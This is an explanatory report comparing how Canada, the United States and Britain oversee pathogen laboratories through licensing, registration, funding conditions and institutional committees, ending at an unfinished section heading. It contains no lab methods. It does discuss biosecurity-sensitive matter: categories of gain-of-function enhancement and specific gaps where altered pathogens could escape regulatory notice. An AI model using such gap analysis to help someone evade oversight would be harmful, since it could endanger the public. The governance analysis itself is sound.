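# National oversight of pathogen research: which designs have been accountable and effective

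## What pathogen oversight covers and how to judge it

Scientists keep and grow dangerous microbes to diagnose disease, develop vaccines and treatments, and find out how infections spread. Sometimes the work infects the people who do it, and in the worst case it could start an outbreak outside the laboratory. Governments therefore control it. Some require a licence, some write safety rules into the terms of research grants, and many leave much of the judgement to a committee inside the university or company. Which arrangement works best is hard to settle, partly because "works" can mean that outsiders can hold somebody to account or that fewer people get hurt.

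### What can go wrong

The simplest accident is an exposure incident, in which an agent may have infected or poisoned somebody in the laboratory, for example when a needle slips or a tube breaks and someone breathes in the spray. Any infection that results is called a laboratory-acquired infection (LAI). The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) attributes most recent LAIs to human factors, such as missing or misused protective equipment, ignored risk assessments, needle injuries and poor training, rather than to engineering failures. Human factors are harder to oversee, because an inspector can test an air filter but cannot easily see how staff behave when no inspector is there.

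An agent can also leave the building on a worker, in waste or air, or by post. In 2015 the US Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The year before, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes both cases. According to the agencies involved, neither made anyone ill. The smallpox vials could also have been stolen without anyone noticing.

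Some experiments are dangerous because they succeed. By 2011 two NIH-funded teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The published method of such an experiment may be a hazard even if no virus escapes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, the dispute over those projects made "gain of function" a common term in public debate. The term refers to experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread.

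Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidental exposure to, or release of, biological agents. Biosecurity protects those agents and related knowledge from theft, loss, misuse or deliberate release. The two overlap considerably, and British and Canadian officials told GAO that good biosafety also takes care of many biosecurity problems. Gain-of-function research involves both, because someone could accidentally release the altered virus or copy it.

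### Risk groups and containment levels

Regulators classify agents and laboratories on two scales, each running from 1 to 4. A risk group ranks an agent by the harm it can do to a person and a population. A containment level, which Americans call a biosafety level (BSL), describes a laboratory's design and working practices. The table below compares them. Its risk group definitions come from NIH, as the Congressional Research Service reproduces them, its example agents from St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, and its precautions from GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026).

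| Class | Risk group: what the agent does | Example agent | Containment level: typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not cause disease in healthy adults | Baker's yeast | Open bench; coat, gloves and eye protection |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious; prevention or treatment often exists | *Salmonella* | As level 1, with a ventilated safety cabinet for anything that may splash or form an aerosol |
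| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may exist; low risk to the community | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | All work in a safety cabinet; respirators where necessary |
| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease; usually no prevention or treatment; high risk to the community | Ebola virus | Airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust air; often a full-body suit |

Few countries have a level 4 laboratory. GAO counted 19, plus Taiwan, and four more countries that were planning or building them. Level 3 laboratories are far more common. In 2022 the US register of laboratories holding the most closely regulated agents included 187 organisations with level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4. Laboratories that hold none of those agents do not have to register.

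A risk group 3 agent does not always need a level 3 laboratory, though reading straight across the table suggests that it does. WHO concedes that earlier editions of its manual encouraged this reading, and the current edition drops it. WHO distinguishes between a hazard and a risk. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus is a hazard, but it poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood, so the risk depends on the procedure and on the competence of whoever carries it out. When WHO (2021) published the new edition, it used COVID-19 as an example. People ran rapid tests for the virus outside laboratories, while growing the same virus called for heightened precautions. Genetic modification also makes risk groups harder to apply, since an altered agent may be more or less dangerous than its parent. In its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft biosafety policy, NIH asks whether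 risk groups are still useful as a starting point.

A list-based rule applies when a laboratory handles a named agent, so it is easy to check but doesn't cover anything off the list. A risk-based rule applies when somebody judges the work hazardous enough. It can cover much more, but how well it works depends on who makes that judgment. In the United States, the institution chooses a project's containment level in consultation with the scientist who leads it.

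### Three designs

Under statutory licensing, the law forbids both private companies and universities from working with pathogens without a permit, whoever funds the work, and a government regulator decides who may hold which pathogens. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, for example, covers thousands of pathogens. The Public Health Agency of Canada issues the licences, and the worst violations carry up to ten years in prison. A registration scheme can have the same force. In the United States, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, must register first. That list is shorter, with 68 entries in August 2024.

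A funder condition is a safety rule that an institution must follow because it accepts a grant or contract. Its legal basis is the agreement, so it covers only those who take the money, and the funding agency makes the decisions. The current American example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding experiments that would make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways where serious harm to society could follow, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies had 180 days from July to write the guidance that puts the policy into operation. The policy largely does not cover privately funded scientists, and its drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such work would take further legislation. A condition can still extend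 beyond the project that the grant pays for. An institution that receives NIH money for genetic engineering research must follow NIH's biosafety guidelines in all its research of that kind, including work that others fund.

Under institutional self-review, a committee at the institution doing the research approves and monitors it. Most members are colleagues of the researchers whose work they review. WHO defines such a committee as an independent review group that reports to senior management, but reporting to management may limit that independence. A statute, a funder or the institution's own policy may require the committee. In the United States, NIH requires an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at institutions that receive its funding for genetic engineering work. Many institutions choose to have their IBCs review other hazardous projects too.

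Most countries mix these designs. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the proceedings of an international workshop published by the National Academies, describes layers of laws, funding terms, institutional review and codes of conduct that apply to the same project at different stages. How a country combines them depends on its legal traditions and experience. Even Canada's licensing regime gives laboratory staff the main responsibility for managing risk, and inspectors verify that they have done it. The Microbiologist reported that WHO's recent biosecurity guidance favours an institutional committee with national oversight above it. Some countries have no regulatory guidance on laboratory biosafety.

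Which rules apply depends on the pathogen and on who funds the work. An American university that studies Ebola virus on an NIH grant must register under the select agent law, satisfy the conditions of the grant, and take any genetic engineering to its IBC. A company that studies West Nile virus with its investors' money faces none of these requirements, because West Nile virus is not on the select agent list and no federal grant is involved. The company is still subject to ordinary workplace safety law and to any review it chooses to set up.

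Nobody planned this patchwork as a whole. The rules mostly followed events:

- In the 1970s biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) argued over whether the results might be dangerous, and NIH responded with the guidelines that its grantees still follow.
- In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that held the virus, and Britain put pathogen laboratories under its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.
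- In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and in 2002 Congress passed the act behind today's select agent rules.
- In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped into the English countryside, after which Britain moved the inspection of animal pathogen laboratories to the Health and Safety Executive as well.

The events that prompted each country's rules influenced what those rules cover. Britain and Canada, whose rules grew out of accidents and outbreaks (for Canada, SARS in 2003), regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens. The American statute grew out of terrorism and covers only listed agents.

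### Accountable and effective

A regime is accountable if outsiders can learn what happened, demand reasons and see consequences follow. It is effective if it covers the risky work and makes harm rarer or smaller than it would otherwise be. Effectiveness is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the regime. A country with no recorded laboratory infections may have excellent oversight, scientists who would have been just as careful without it, or no one keeping track of infections.

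The best-known yardstick comes from GAO, which in 2017 judged the US select agent programme against five elements of effective oversight:

- Independence: the overseer is structurally separate from the organisations it oversees.
- Ability to perform reviews: it has the access and working knowledge to check compliance.
- Technical expertise: it has enough staff who can make sound safety and security assessments.
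- Transparency: it gives key information, as applicable, to those whom the operations affect most.
- Enforcement authority: it has clear and sufficient power to make organisations comply.

GAO had already applied these five elements to nuclear safety and to oil and gas, where accidents are unlikely but can do damage far away. It then consulted officials of the select agent programme, two professional societies and a panel of experts, who generally agreed that the elements suited pathogen laboratories. The case for using them therefore rests on experience in other industries and on expert opinion. GAO did not show that regimes with more of the elements have fewer accidents.

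The list is useful but incomplete. All five elements describe the overseer, and none covers how much of the dangerous work falls within its remit, so a regulator could meet all five while the riskiest experiments went on somewhere it had no authority. None of the elements involves counting infections either. GAO made 11 recommendations to the select agent programme, some of them because the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it inspected. GAO has since marked all 11 as implemented, based on evidence such as new procedures, an external review, risk scores for scheduling inspections, and training courses. These changes probably improved how the programme operates, but they don't measure whether it prevents infections.

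A regime can therefore be accountable without being effective. The anthrax shipments come close to an example. After the Department of Defense found the error, the case became public and a House subcommittee held a hearing, so outsiders learned what had happened and demanded an explanation, but by then the parcels had been going out for 12 years. Narrow coverage has a similar effect, since a regulator may publish every incident involving a listed agent but be open about only a small part of the work.

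The reverse is possible too. Swiss regulators can prosecute, suspend work and close laboratories, and they release some information about licences on request, but they do not share information on laboratory exposures. A Swiss official explained to GAO that exposures generally do not affect the public. Most exposures presumably do end with the person exposed, and Swiss laboratories may well be very safe. But the Birmingham outbreak also began with one infection, and Swiss citizens have little information for judging how well their regulator handles such cases.

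Accountability should make oversight more effective in the long run, because regulators and laboratories can learn from accidents they hear about. But biosecurity limits openness. To check on a laboratory, an outsider would need some information that WHO tells laboratories never to share with unauthorised people, such as which agents they hold and where they store them.

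## Statutory licensing of pathogen laboratories

Licensing laws ban work with pathogens unless the laboratory has a licence. Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) makes it an offence to knowingly possess, grow, store, move or dispose of a human pathogen without a licence, which the Public Health Agency issues on behalf of the Minister of Health. A laboratory that knowingly stores a pathogen without a licence is therefore breaking the law even if nothing goes wrong.

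At its most basic, licensing gives a government a record of who holds which pathogens. Before 2009, Canada's federal oversight covered imported pathogens but not domestic ones, according to the impact statement in Canada Gazette's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2014). When SARS reached the country in 2003, no law required Canadian laboratories to report that they were working with samples of the virus, so officials could not tell how big the problem might be.

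### The steps of a licence

Canadian law requires a licence for work with any micro-organism, nucleic acid or protein that is either listed on a public registry or, if unlisted, falls into risk group 2, 3 or 4. Work with risk group 1 organisms needs no licence. Synthetic versions are covered too, so a scientist who builds a covered virus from ordered DNA needs a licence. The law does not cover pathogens where they occur naturally, such as inside a patient, until someone cultivates or deliberately collects them. Nobody may work with agents on a separate schedule, and in 2023 the only one was smallpox, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (HPTA)*.

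In Canada, the applicant describes the facility and the activities, and the Minister may issue a licence only if the work "poses no undue risk" to the public. The Minister must give written reasons for a refusal. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) also require applicants who intend to do research to have a written plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks. Diagnostic laboratories that do no research are exempt, because Canadian officials consider research the riskiest kind of work. Since March 2026, individual applicants must also live in Canada, and organisations must be Canadian.

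American laboratories apply to either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service, depending on whether the agent threatens people or farms. Officials inspect the laboratory before they issue a certificate. Some laboratories never get through this stage, according to former CDC officials interviewed for *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the American programme written with AI regulation in mind. The interviewees thought registration was very effective. They are not neutral, because they had worked for the programme as inspectors, but they are among the few people who have seen the applications that failed.

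Each licence needs a responsible person. In Canada this is the biological safety officer, who must know enough microbiology for the risks involved. The officer checks the licence application, arranges training, inspects the laboratory and reports problems to the licence holder. Naming an officer does not reduce the licence holder's duties. American laboratories name a "responsible official" with a similar job. Dutch regulators go further and accredit safety officers for work with genetically modified organisms. They review an officer's credentials, require a two-day course on the law, and require a new review before the officer can supervise work at a higher containment level. Dutch officials told GAO that the officer, unlike a regulator, can be on site every day. But the officer usually works for the organisation being checked, and Canadian law allows an individual applicant to be his or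 her own safety officer.

The American regime is most demanding in its vetting of staff. Everyone must pass an FBI security risk assessment before getting access to a select agent. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 active assessments in 2024 and denied access to 18 people that year. Canada requires security clearance only to enter the part of a facility that holds certain risk group 3 and 4 agents or more than a set amount of certain toxins (half a milligram for botulinum). The Canadian regulations take most of their list of these agents and toxins from the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls. The version in force until March 2026 required applicants for clearance to supply fingerprints, five years of addresses and employers, and details of their partner and of long trips abroad. People without clearance can enter only if someone who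 has it supervises them.

Canada had 439 clearances in March 2019, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* (2019). The United States has roughly nine times Canada's population and vets more than twice as many people per capita, even allowing for the different years.

All Canadian licence holders must also follow the Canadian Biosafety Standard, and the Minister can add any other licence conditions that seem necessary to protect the public. Since January 2026, for example, risk group 4 laboratories have had to meet extra biosecurity requirements as a condition of their licence, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026). Licence conditions can quickly tighten the rules for two laboratories without affecting a thousand others, but they receive less scrutiny because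 they do not go through the procedure that governs regulations.

Regulators disagree about how closely to track stocks. American inspectors count vials and compare them with the laboratory's log. British and Canadian inspectors do not do this at every inspection, because their agencies have not found that strict inventories reduce biosafety risks. The Canadian standard still requires high-containment laboratories to keep an inventory detailed enough to reveal a missing vial, and inspectors can ask to see it. Counting vials is a weak defence against theft, because a thief could take a smear from one and grow more. American laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. One laboratory found the missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors. Defenders of inventories could fairly reply that bad records can leave smallpox vials forgotten in a storage room for decades.

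Controls on transfers are less contentious. A Canadian scientist who wants to send a pathogen to another laboratory must first tell the safety officer and take reasonable care to check that the recipient has a licence for it (or doesn't need one). If a parcel of a security-sensitive agent is more than 24 hours late, the recipient must start looking for it and tell the safety officer. American regulation began with transfers. In the 1990s a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories that transferred select agents to register. Laboratories that only kept them did not have to register until the 2002 act.

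Laboratories change after they are licensed, so the rules need to cover those changes. An American laboratory must apply for an amendment before it adds an agent, changes what it does with one, replaces its responsible official or gets a new owner. Canada is looser, because its licences can name a whole risk group instead of particular agents, which lets a laboratory take up another agent from that group without a new application. Holders of risk group 3 and 4 licences must still tell the Minister before they alter the building, equipment or procedures in a way that could affect containment. Canadian licences last at most five years for risk group 2, three for risk group 3 and one for risk group 4, while American registrations last up to three years. The Canadian Minister can set a shorter term and must consider the applicant's compliance over the previous ten years.

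The last step is taking the licence away, and Canadian law gives the holder considerable protection. The holder first gets a chance to respond, and the Minister then sends a registered letter with reasons. The suspension takes effect 31 days after the letter arrives, but it is put on hold if the holder asks for a review within 30 days. A panel of three experts, one chosen by the Minister, one by the holder and the third by the other two, has 60 days to report, and the Minister then has another 60 days to make a final decision. A laboratory that contests the suspension could therefore keep working for five months or more, subject to any interim safety measures that the Minister orders. When there is serious and imminent danger, the Minister can suspend the licence immediately by notifying the holder.

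By 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were registered, the American programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as a sign that risky behaviour would be more common without the programme. That seems right, although a suspension mainly shows that inspectors found violations, and some violations are much more dangerous than others.

### How much work each regime covers

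Canada had 1,052 active licences in 2024, as Tran, Gauthier and colleagues report in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (2025). There were 975 for risk group 2, 71 for risk group 3 (some of which also cover security-sensitive agents), two for risk group 4, and four for security-sensitive agents. Private businesses held about half of the licences (523), academic institutions held 221 and hospitals held 166. Two belonged to do-it-yourself biologists, who experiment outside any institution. The Act also covers some who might not think of themselves as working with dangerous pathogens, such as food companies that handle them for quality control.

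The American programme had 230 registered organisations in the same year, in a country with about eight times Canada's population. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one American registration can cover several laboratories, but that cannot explain such a wide gap. The main reason is that 93 per cent of Canadian licences are for risk group 2, and few American laboratories working at that level hold a select agent.

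GAO found in 2017 that Canada, like Britain, regulates all potentially hazardous pathogens. Canadian officials said they include even risk group 2 laboratories because they want a full picture of the relevant biological work in the country.

The best evidence on whether that breadth improves safety is the record of accidents in Canadian laboratories. Of the 75 known agents involved in confirmed exposure incidents there in 2024, 57 were not security-sensitive, so a regime limited to Canada's security list would have missed about three quarters of them. Most of the missed agents were in risk group 2, which rarely causes serious disease, so the list would have covered a larger share of the potential harm than of the incidents. It would still have left out nine cases involving risk group 3 agents.

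Britain gets its broad coverage from several laws at once. The House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, in *The regulatory framework*, described the arrangement as it stood in 2008:

- A laboratory that wanted to work with an unmodified human pathogen had to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) at least 20 days before it began. HSE could then ask for more information. The rules came from general regulations on hazardous substances at work.
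- Anyone who wanted to work with a genetically modified pathogen in containment class 2, 3 or 4 had to send HSE a risk assessment. For class 3 or 4 they also had to wait for permission.
- Certain animal pathogens needed a licence, usually for five years, which officials granted after an inspection.
- The police could impose security measures on laboratories that held agents on a list in the anti-terrorism legislation. There were around 400 such laboratories.

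These laws could classify the same virus very differently. Foot-and-mouth virus was in the highest category for animal pathogens but in the lowest for human ones, because it does not endanger people.

After the virus escaped in 2007, Sir Bill Callaghan reviewed the regulations for the government and recommended a single framework based on risk assessment. This started an argument over whether regulators should license laboratories at all. Callaghan thought licensing was rigid, and pointed out that the regulator of animal pathogens could do little to a bad laboratory except remove its licence. HSE considered its own approach more modern. But the biological safety adviser at Glasgow University warned that notification could allow poor practice in the short term, and his counterpart at Oxford thought the licensing process for animal pathogens was more rigorous than the process for human ones.

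HSE's own practice somewhat weakened its case. Where the law required only notice, HSE still wrote to laboratories telling them to expect a second letter confirming that they could begin, so in effect it ran a permission system. The difference would have mattered only if a laboratory refused to wait, because one that started work after 20 days without the second letter would presumably have been within its rights. The committee recommended that the law require permission for all work at containment levels 3 and 4.

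Britain never adopted the single framework. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* attributes this to the legal complexity of merging workplace safety law with animal health law, and to the division of powers between London, Edinburgh and Cardiff. Instead, HSE, which already inspected animal pathogen laboratories, took over licensing them in 2015, so laboratories now deal with one agency but still under separate laws.

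### Lists and risk assessments

Because lists are easy to check, inspectors need less expertise, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out, and laboratories have less room to argue. Clarity matters even more when breaking the rules is a crime, since people should be able to find out in advance what is criminal.

Under Canadian law, a court cannot convict anyone of an offence involving an agent on the registry unless, at the time, the registry was reasonably accessible and showed the agent's risk group. If the agent is not on the registry, prosecutors would have to persuade the court that it belongs in risk group 2 or above. The Act defines risk group 2 as posing "a moderate risk to the health of individuals", and experts could easily disagree about whether a new virus meets that definition.

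A country can use both a list of agents and a general definition, as Canada does. In everyday work, Canadian scientists look up an agent in the registry, much as they would under a list-based regime. The definition covers agents that are missing from the list because they are new, altered or overlooked.

American officials review the select agent list at least every two years, and they must consider an agent's effects on health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. These criteria are sensible for anthrax but much harder to apply to a virus that nobody has made yet. As Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue, this is the programme's greatest weakness, because engineered pathogens could cause the worst biological disasters.

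Governments can reduce some of the delay in updating lists, although officials still have to know about an agent before they can list it. Canada used to keep its lists in schedules to the Act, and in March 2026 it replaced most of them with the registry, which the Minister can update without making a regulation. If an update makes it unlawful for someone to keep an agent, they have 30 days to get a licence, transfer the agent or destroy it. As a partial check on this power, the Act requires the Minister's advisory committee to publish its advice.

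Risk assessments can overstate or understate risk. The Society for General Microbiology complained to the British committee that regulators now treated as dangerous some microbes that students had once handled in practical classes. Another witness warned that people will take the top category less seriously if it comes to include pathogens that don't belong there. Understating risk is probably more dangerous. The scientists who want to do an experiment usually make the first assessment of it, and even informed experts disagree about the risk of engineered pathogens.

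That difficulty may be one reason the United States has not changed course. Reformers have proposed a more risk-based select agent programme several times without success. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why, but suggest that inspectors may lack the expertise or that CDC may fear liability if an assessment turns out wrong. A White House committee considered the idea in January 2017 and noted that the chemical, nuclear and airline industries had significantly reduced the number and severity of incidents by focusing on risk. This is encouraging, but a laboratory that makes a new virus cannot learn from frequent minor failures of well-understood machinery, as those industries can.

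Even the broad regimes rely on lists of pathogens for security. Canada uses one to decide who needs clearance, Britain uses one to decide where the police get involved, and the United States has a shorter list of "tier 1" agents within its main list. Using lists for security and broader rules for safety seems reasonable, because a terrorist is likely to want an agent known to kill people, while a laboratory worker can be infected by almost any pathogen.

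### One experiment in three countries

The table shows what each country's rules would require if the company that studies West Nile virus with its investors' money were small and decided to alter the virus so that it spreads more easily. The British column uses the rules that the parliamentary committee described in 2008.

| | Canada | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the ordinary virus | Licence needed first | No registration | Notice to HSE 20 days before work starts |
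| Altering it | Written notice to the licence holder and safety officer | No federal approval | Risk assessment to HSE; permission needed at class 3 or 4 |
| Outside review of the experiment itself | Only if the licence requires it or no longer covers the virus | None | HSE |

In the United States, the company remains outside the select agent rules after altering the virus, and largely outside the conditions that come with federal money. The government could add the altered virus to the select agent list, but only after learning that it existed.

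The result would be different if the company were working with a select agent. American rules prohibit certain experiments on these agents, such as making them more resistant to drugs, unless senior officials approve. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that the select agent programme had prevented about ten such experiments by late 2021. American rules thus require closer review of individual experiments on select agents than Canadian regulations do.

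In Canada, the company needs a licence to hold even the unmodified virus, so oversight begins before it has altered anything. To get the licence, it must have a risk management plan and a safety officer, and the regulator can refuse the application. After that, the regulator is much less certain to learn about the experiment. Under the regulations, a scientist who intends to make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment must notify the licence holder and the safety officer in writing. The regulations do not require anyone to forward this notice to the Minister. At a large university, the notice at least reaches someone with no stake in the experiment, but in a one-person company the scientist, licence holder and safety officer can be the same person, so nobody else has to be told.

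The regulator would become involved again if the altered virus belonged in a higher risk group than the licence covers, because the company would then need a new or varied licence before making it. The Minister could also require the company in its licence to report such experiments. If the company had started with a harmless organism and accidentally made something dangerous, it would have to tell the Minister without delay, then destroy the result or send it to a licensed laboratory. These rules take effect only if someone inside the company notices the risk and judges it correctly.

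Of the three, only the British rules bring the experiment itself before a regulator, because they apply to genetic modification regardless of whether the virus is on a list or who funds the work. Their weak point is that the company makes the first risk assessment. If it placed the altered virus in class 2, it would have to notify HSE but would not have to wait for permission. HSE would still have the assessment and could challenge it.

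All of this assumes that the company is honest. A company that hid its work would break the law in Canada and Britain but might go undetected for some time. Canadian inspectors may enter any workplace where they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is doing regulated work, and suppliers must check a recipient's licence, which makes West Nile virus harder to get. An American supplier of the virus has no select agent registration to check.

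### What licensing costs small laboratories

Independent figures on what a licence costs a small laboratory are hard to find, so the best guide is what the rules require. Some requirements are about the same for laboratories of any size, which makes them a heavier burden for small ones. A company with one bench needs a qualified safety officer, up-to-date knowledge of the rules and, if it does research, a risk plan, just as a university with fifty laboratories does.

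Canada softens this by scaling its requirements to the risk. A risk group 2 licence lasts up to five years, and a laboratory may go uninspected for that whole time. Staff need no clearance unless they work with security-sensitive agents, and an individual can serve as their own safety officer, which weakens oversight but saves the cost of a separate officer. The number of active licences rose from 835 in 2016 to 1,052 in 2024, so licensing does not appear to have driven laboratories away, though some of the growth probably came from laboratories that were slow to join the new scheme. The residency rule of March 2026 may add a cost for small firms run from abroad, though existing licence holders have a grace period, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act*.

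The American regime makes heavier demands on far fewer laboratories. A laboratory must have written security and biosafety plans, have its staff checked by the FBI, be inspected before it can begin work, and amend its registration for each change. The regime is also expensive for the government. In the 2016 fiscal year, the two agencies budgeted about $26.5 million for 276 registered laboratories, or about $96,000 each. Registrations had fallen to 230 by 2024. The burden may have persuaded some laboratories to give up their select agents, but others may have closed, merged or lost interest for unrelated reasons. It is arguably a benefit if laboratories are giving up agents they didn't much need.

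The greater worry is that licensing stops useful work. The British committee feared that stricter precautions for viruses such as foot-and-mouth could deter scientists and make the research prohibitively expensive. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found limited and mixed evidence on whether the American rules had held back research on defences against biological attack. In 2017 GAO could not tell either, because the programme had not worked out which laboratory activities were the most dangerous. Without that knowledge, its managers could not be sure that the gains in safety and security justified the effect on research.

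## Oversight through conditions on research funding

American scientists can work with most pathogens without a federal permit, so the government controls much of that work through the terms of its research grants.

### How a grant term becomes a safety rule

The government usually sets a policy first, and each funding agency then writes the requirements into its own award terms, which bind an institution once it takes the money. For example, after the government issued a policy in 2014 on research that others could misuse, the National Science Foundation, another federal funder, added a grant clause that made grantees responsible for monitoring their own projects. The Center for Cellular Construction's *Dual Use Research of Concern* reproduces the clause.

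If an institution breaks a condition of its funding, the agency can suspend the grant, end it or withhold money without first proving a crime. Because the institution signs the grant agreement, one careless scientist can put colleagues' funding at risk. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own staff.

Funding conditions can also apply abroad. An American agency can require a foreign laboratory to follow American safety rules in return for a grant, whereas a Canadian licence has no force outside Canada. Concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, helped prompt the policy of 2024, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). However, these conditions apply only while the funding lasts. The policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries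 of concern", and a laboratory that loses its only American grant no longer has to follow American rules.

### The four earlier policies

The July 2026 policy replaced policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The 2012 and 2014 policies dealt with "dual use research of concern", meaning research that could easily be used to cause harm. The 2017 rules came out of the dispute over bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Klotz and Koblentz, who advised an arms control group, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

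The 2017 rules applied to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. Agencies had to send a proposal to a review group in the department if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. After five years the group had received three projects. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs public health work at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said that without a consistent definition "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them". The campaign group U.S. Right to Know quotes her in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

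Three may have been about right, because few laboratories try to make dangerous viruses spread more easily, but outsiders could not tell. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had no documented standard for "reasonably anticipated", which left each funding agency to interpret the phrase. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that GAO could not say whether the review group had the expertise to judge the risks, because so little was known about its members.

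GAO concluded that the 2017 rules did not fully meet its elements of effective oversight. It recommended that HHS define the phrase and share non-sensitive information about its reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, a third recommendation concerned the select agent programme. HHS agreed with one recommendation and took no position on the other two. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits, or how many projects involved these pathogens.

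The 2024 policy would have covered far more work, including all select agents, all risk group 4 agents and most of risk group 3. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out that universities had by then written procedures to comply with the policy. Gillum and Vogel studied a two-day workshop on the policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who complained of ambiguous language and a lack of federal guidance they could act on.

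A US administration can attach conditions to research funding without going to Congress, and the next administration can drop them just as easily. Canada has amended its licensing act since 2009 but kept the same basic scheme, so a Canadian university that builds up a biosafety programme can be fairly sure the law will still require it in five years.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. The first is that the work aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

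1. It makes the agent's harmful effects worse. Creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, counts here.
2. It weakens the immune response to the agent, or makes a vaccine against it less effective.
3. It makes the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect.
4. It makes the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
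5. It changes which species or tissues the agent can infect.
6. It makes a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent.
7. It recreates an agent that has been eradicated or has died out, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

The second condition is that the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that cuts off farm exports. This condition narrows the ban a great deal. Virologists often adapt human viruses to mice to study them, and without the second condition the ban could cover almost all of these experiments, because they have the fifth outcome.

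The policy puts projects that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and to serious consequences, in a separate category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund this research only after an outside review. An outcome counts as potential if experts would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy has no matching definition of "substantial risk", so it is unclear where this category ends and banned research begins.

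The policy covers any biological agent that can cause harm, whether or not it is on a list. Its drafters describe this as a deliberate move from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

### From attestation to award

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH funding to grow West Nile virus alongside an experimental antibody and learn which mutations let the virus escape it. Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. A cautious virologist would probably call the project borderline, because the experiment could produce a virus that resists treatment.

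The virologist then takes the project to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A university official called the institutional contact must also certify the application. Every application for federal funding needs this certification, even if the scientist considers the project harmless.

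NIH checks the attestation and is supposed to catch risky projects that the scientist and the university missed. If NIH is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it cannot turn into banned research, perhaps by using a weakened strain.

NIH then sends the documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel that serves all federal agencies. Its members are to include specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The panel's independence is open to question because the funding agencies set it up. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in an emergency or for work critical to national security. NIH makes the final decision, and the panel must publish a yearly report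 on its recommendations.

If NIH funds the project, the mitigation plan becomes part of the terms of the grant. The committee must check at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work turns out to be riskier than expected, the virologist must stop and tell the committee, the institutional contact and NIH. If the work may meet the definition of banned research, the virologist must tell them within 24 hours.

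A scientist who attests that a project raises no concerns avoids outside review, so much depends on whether anyone checks these attestations. The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of them each year, but the policy sets no minimum. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year, so auditing even a few per cent would be a lot of work for one panel. Still, under the 2017 rules the review group saw only the proposals that funding agencies chose to refer. If the new panel uses its power to audit at random, it has a much better chance than the earlier group of finding projects that should have been referred.

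### What happens when someone breaks the terms

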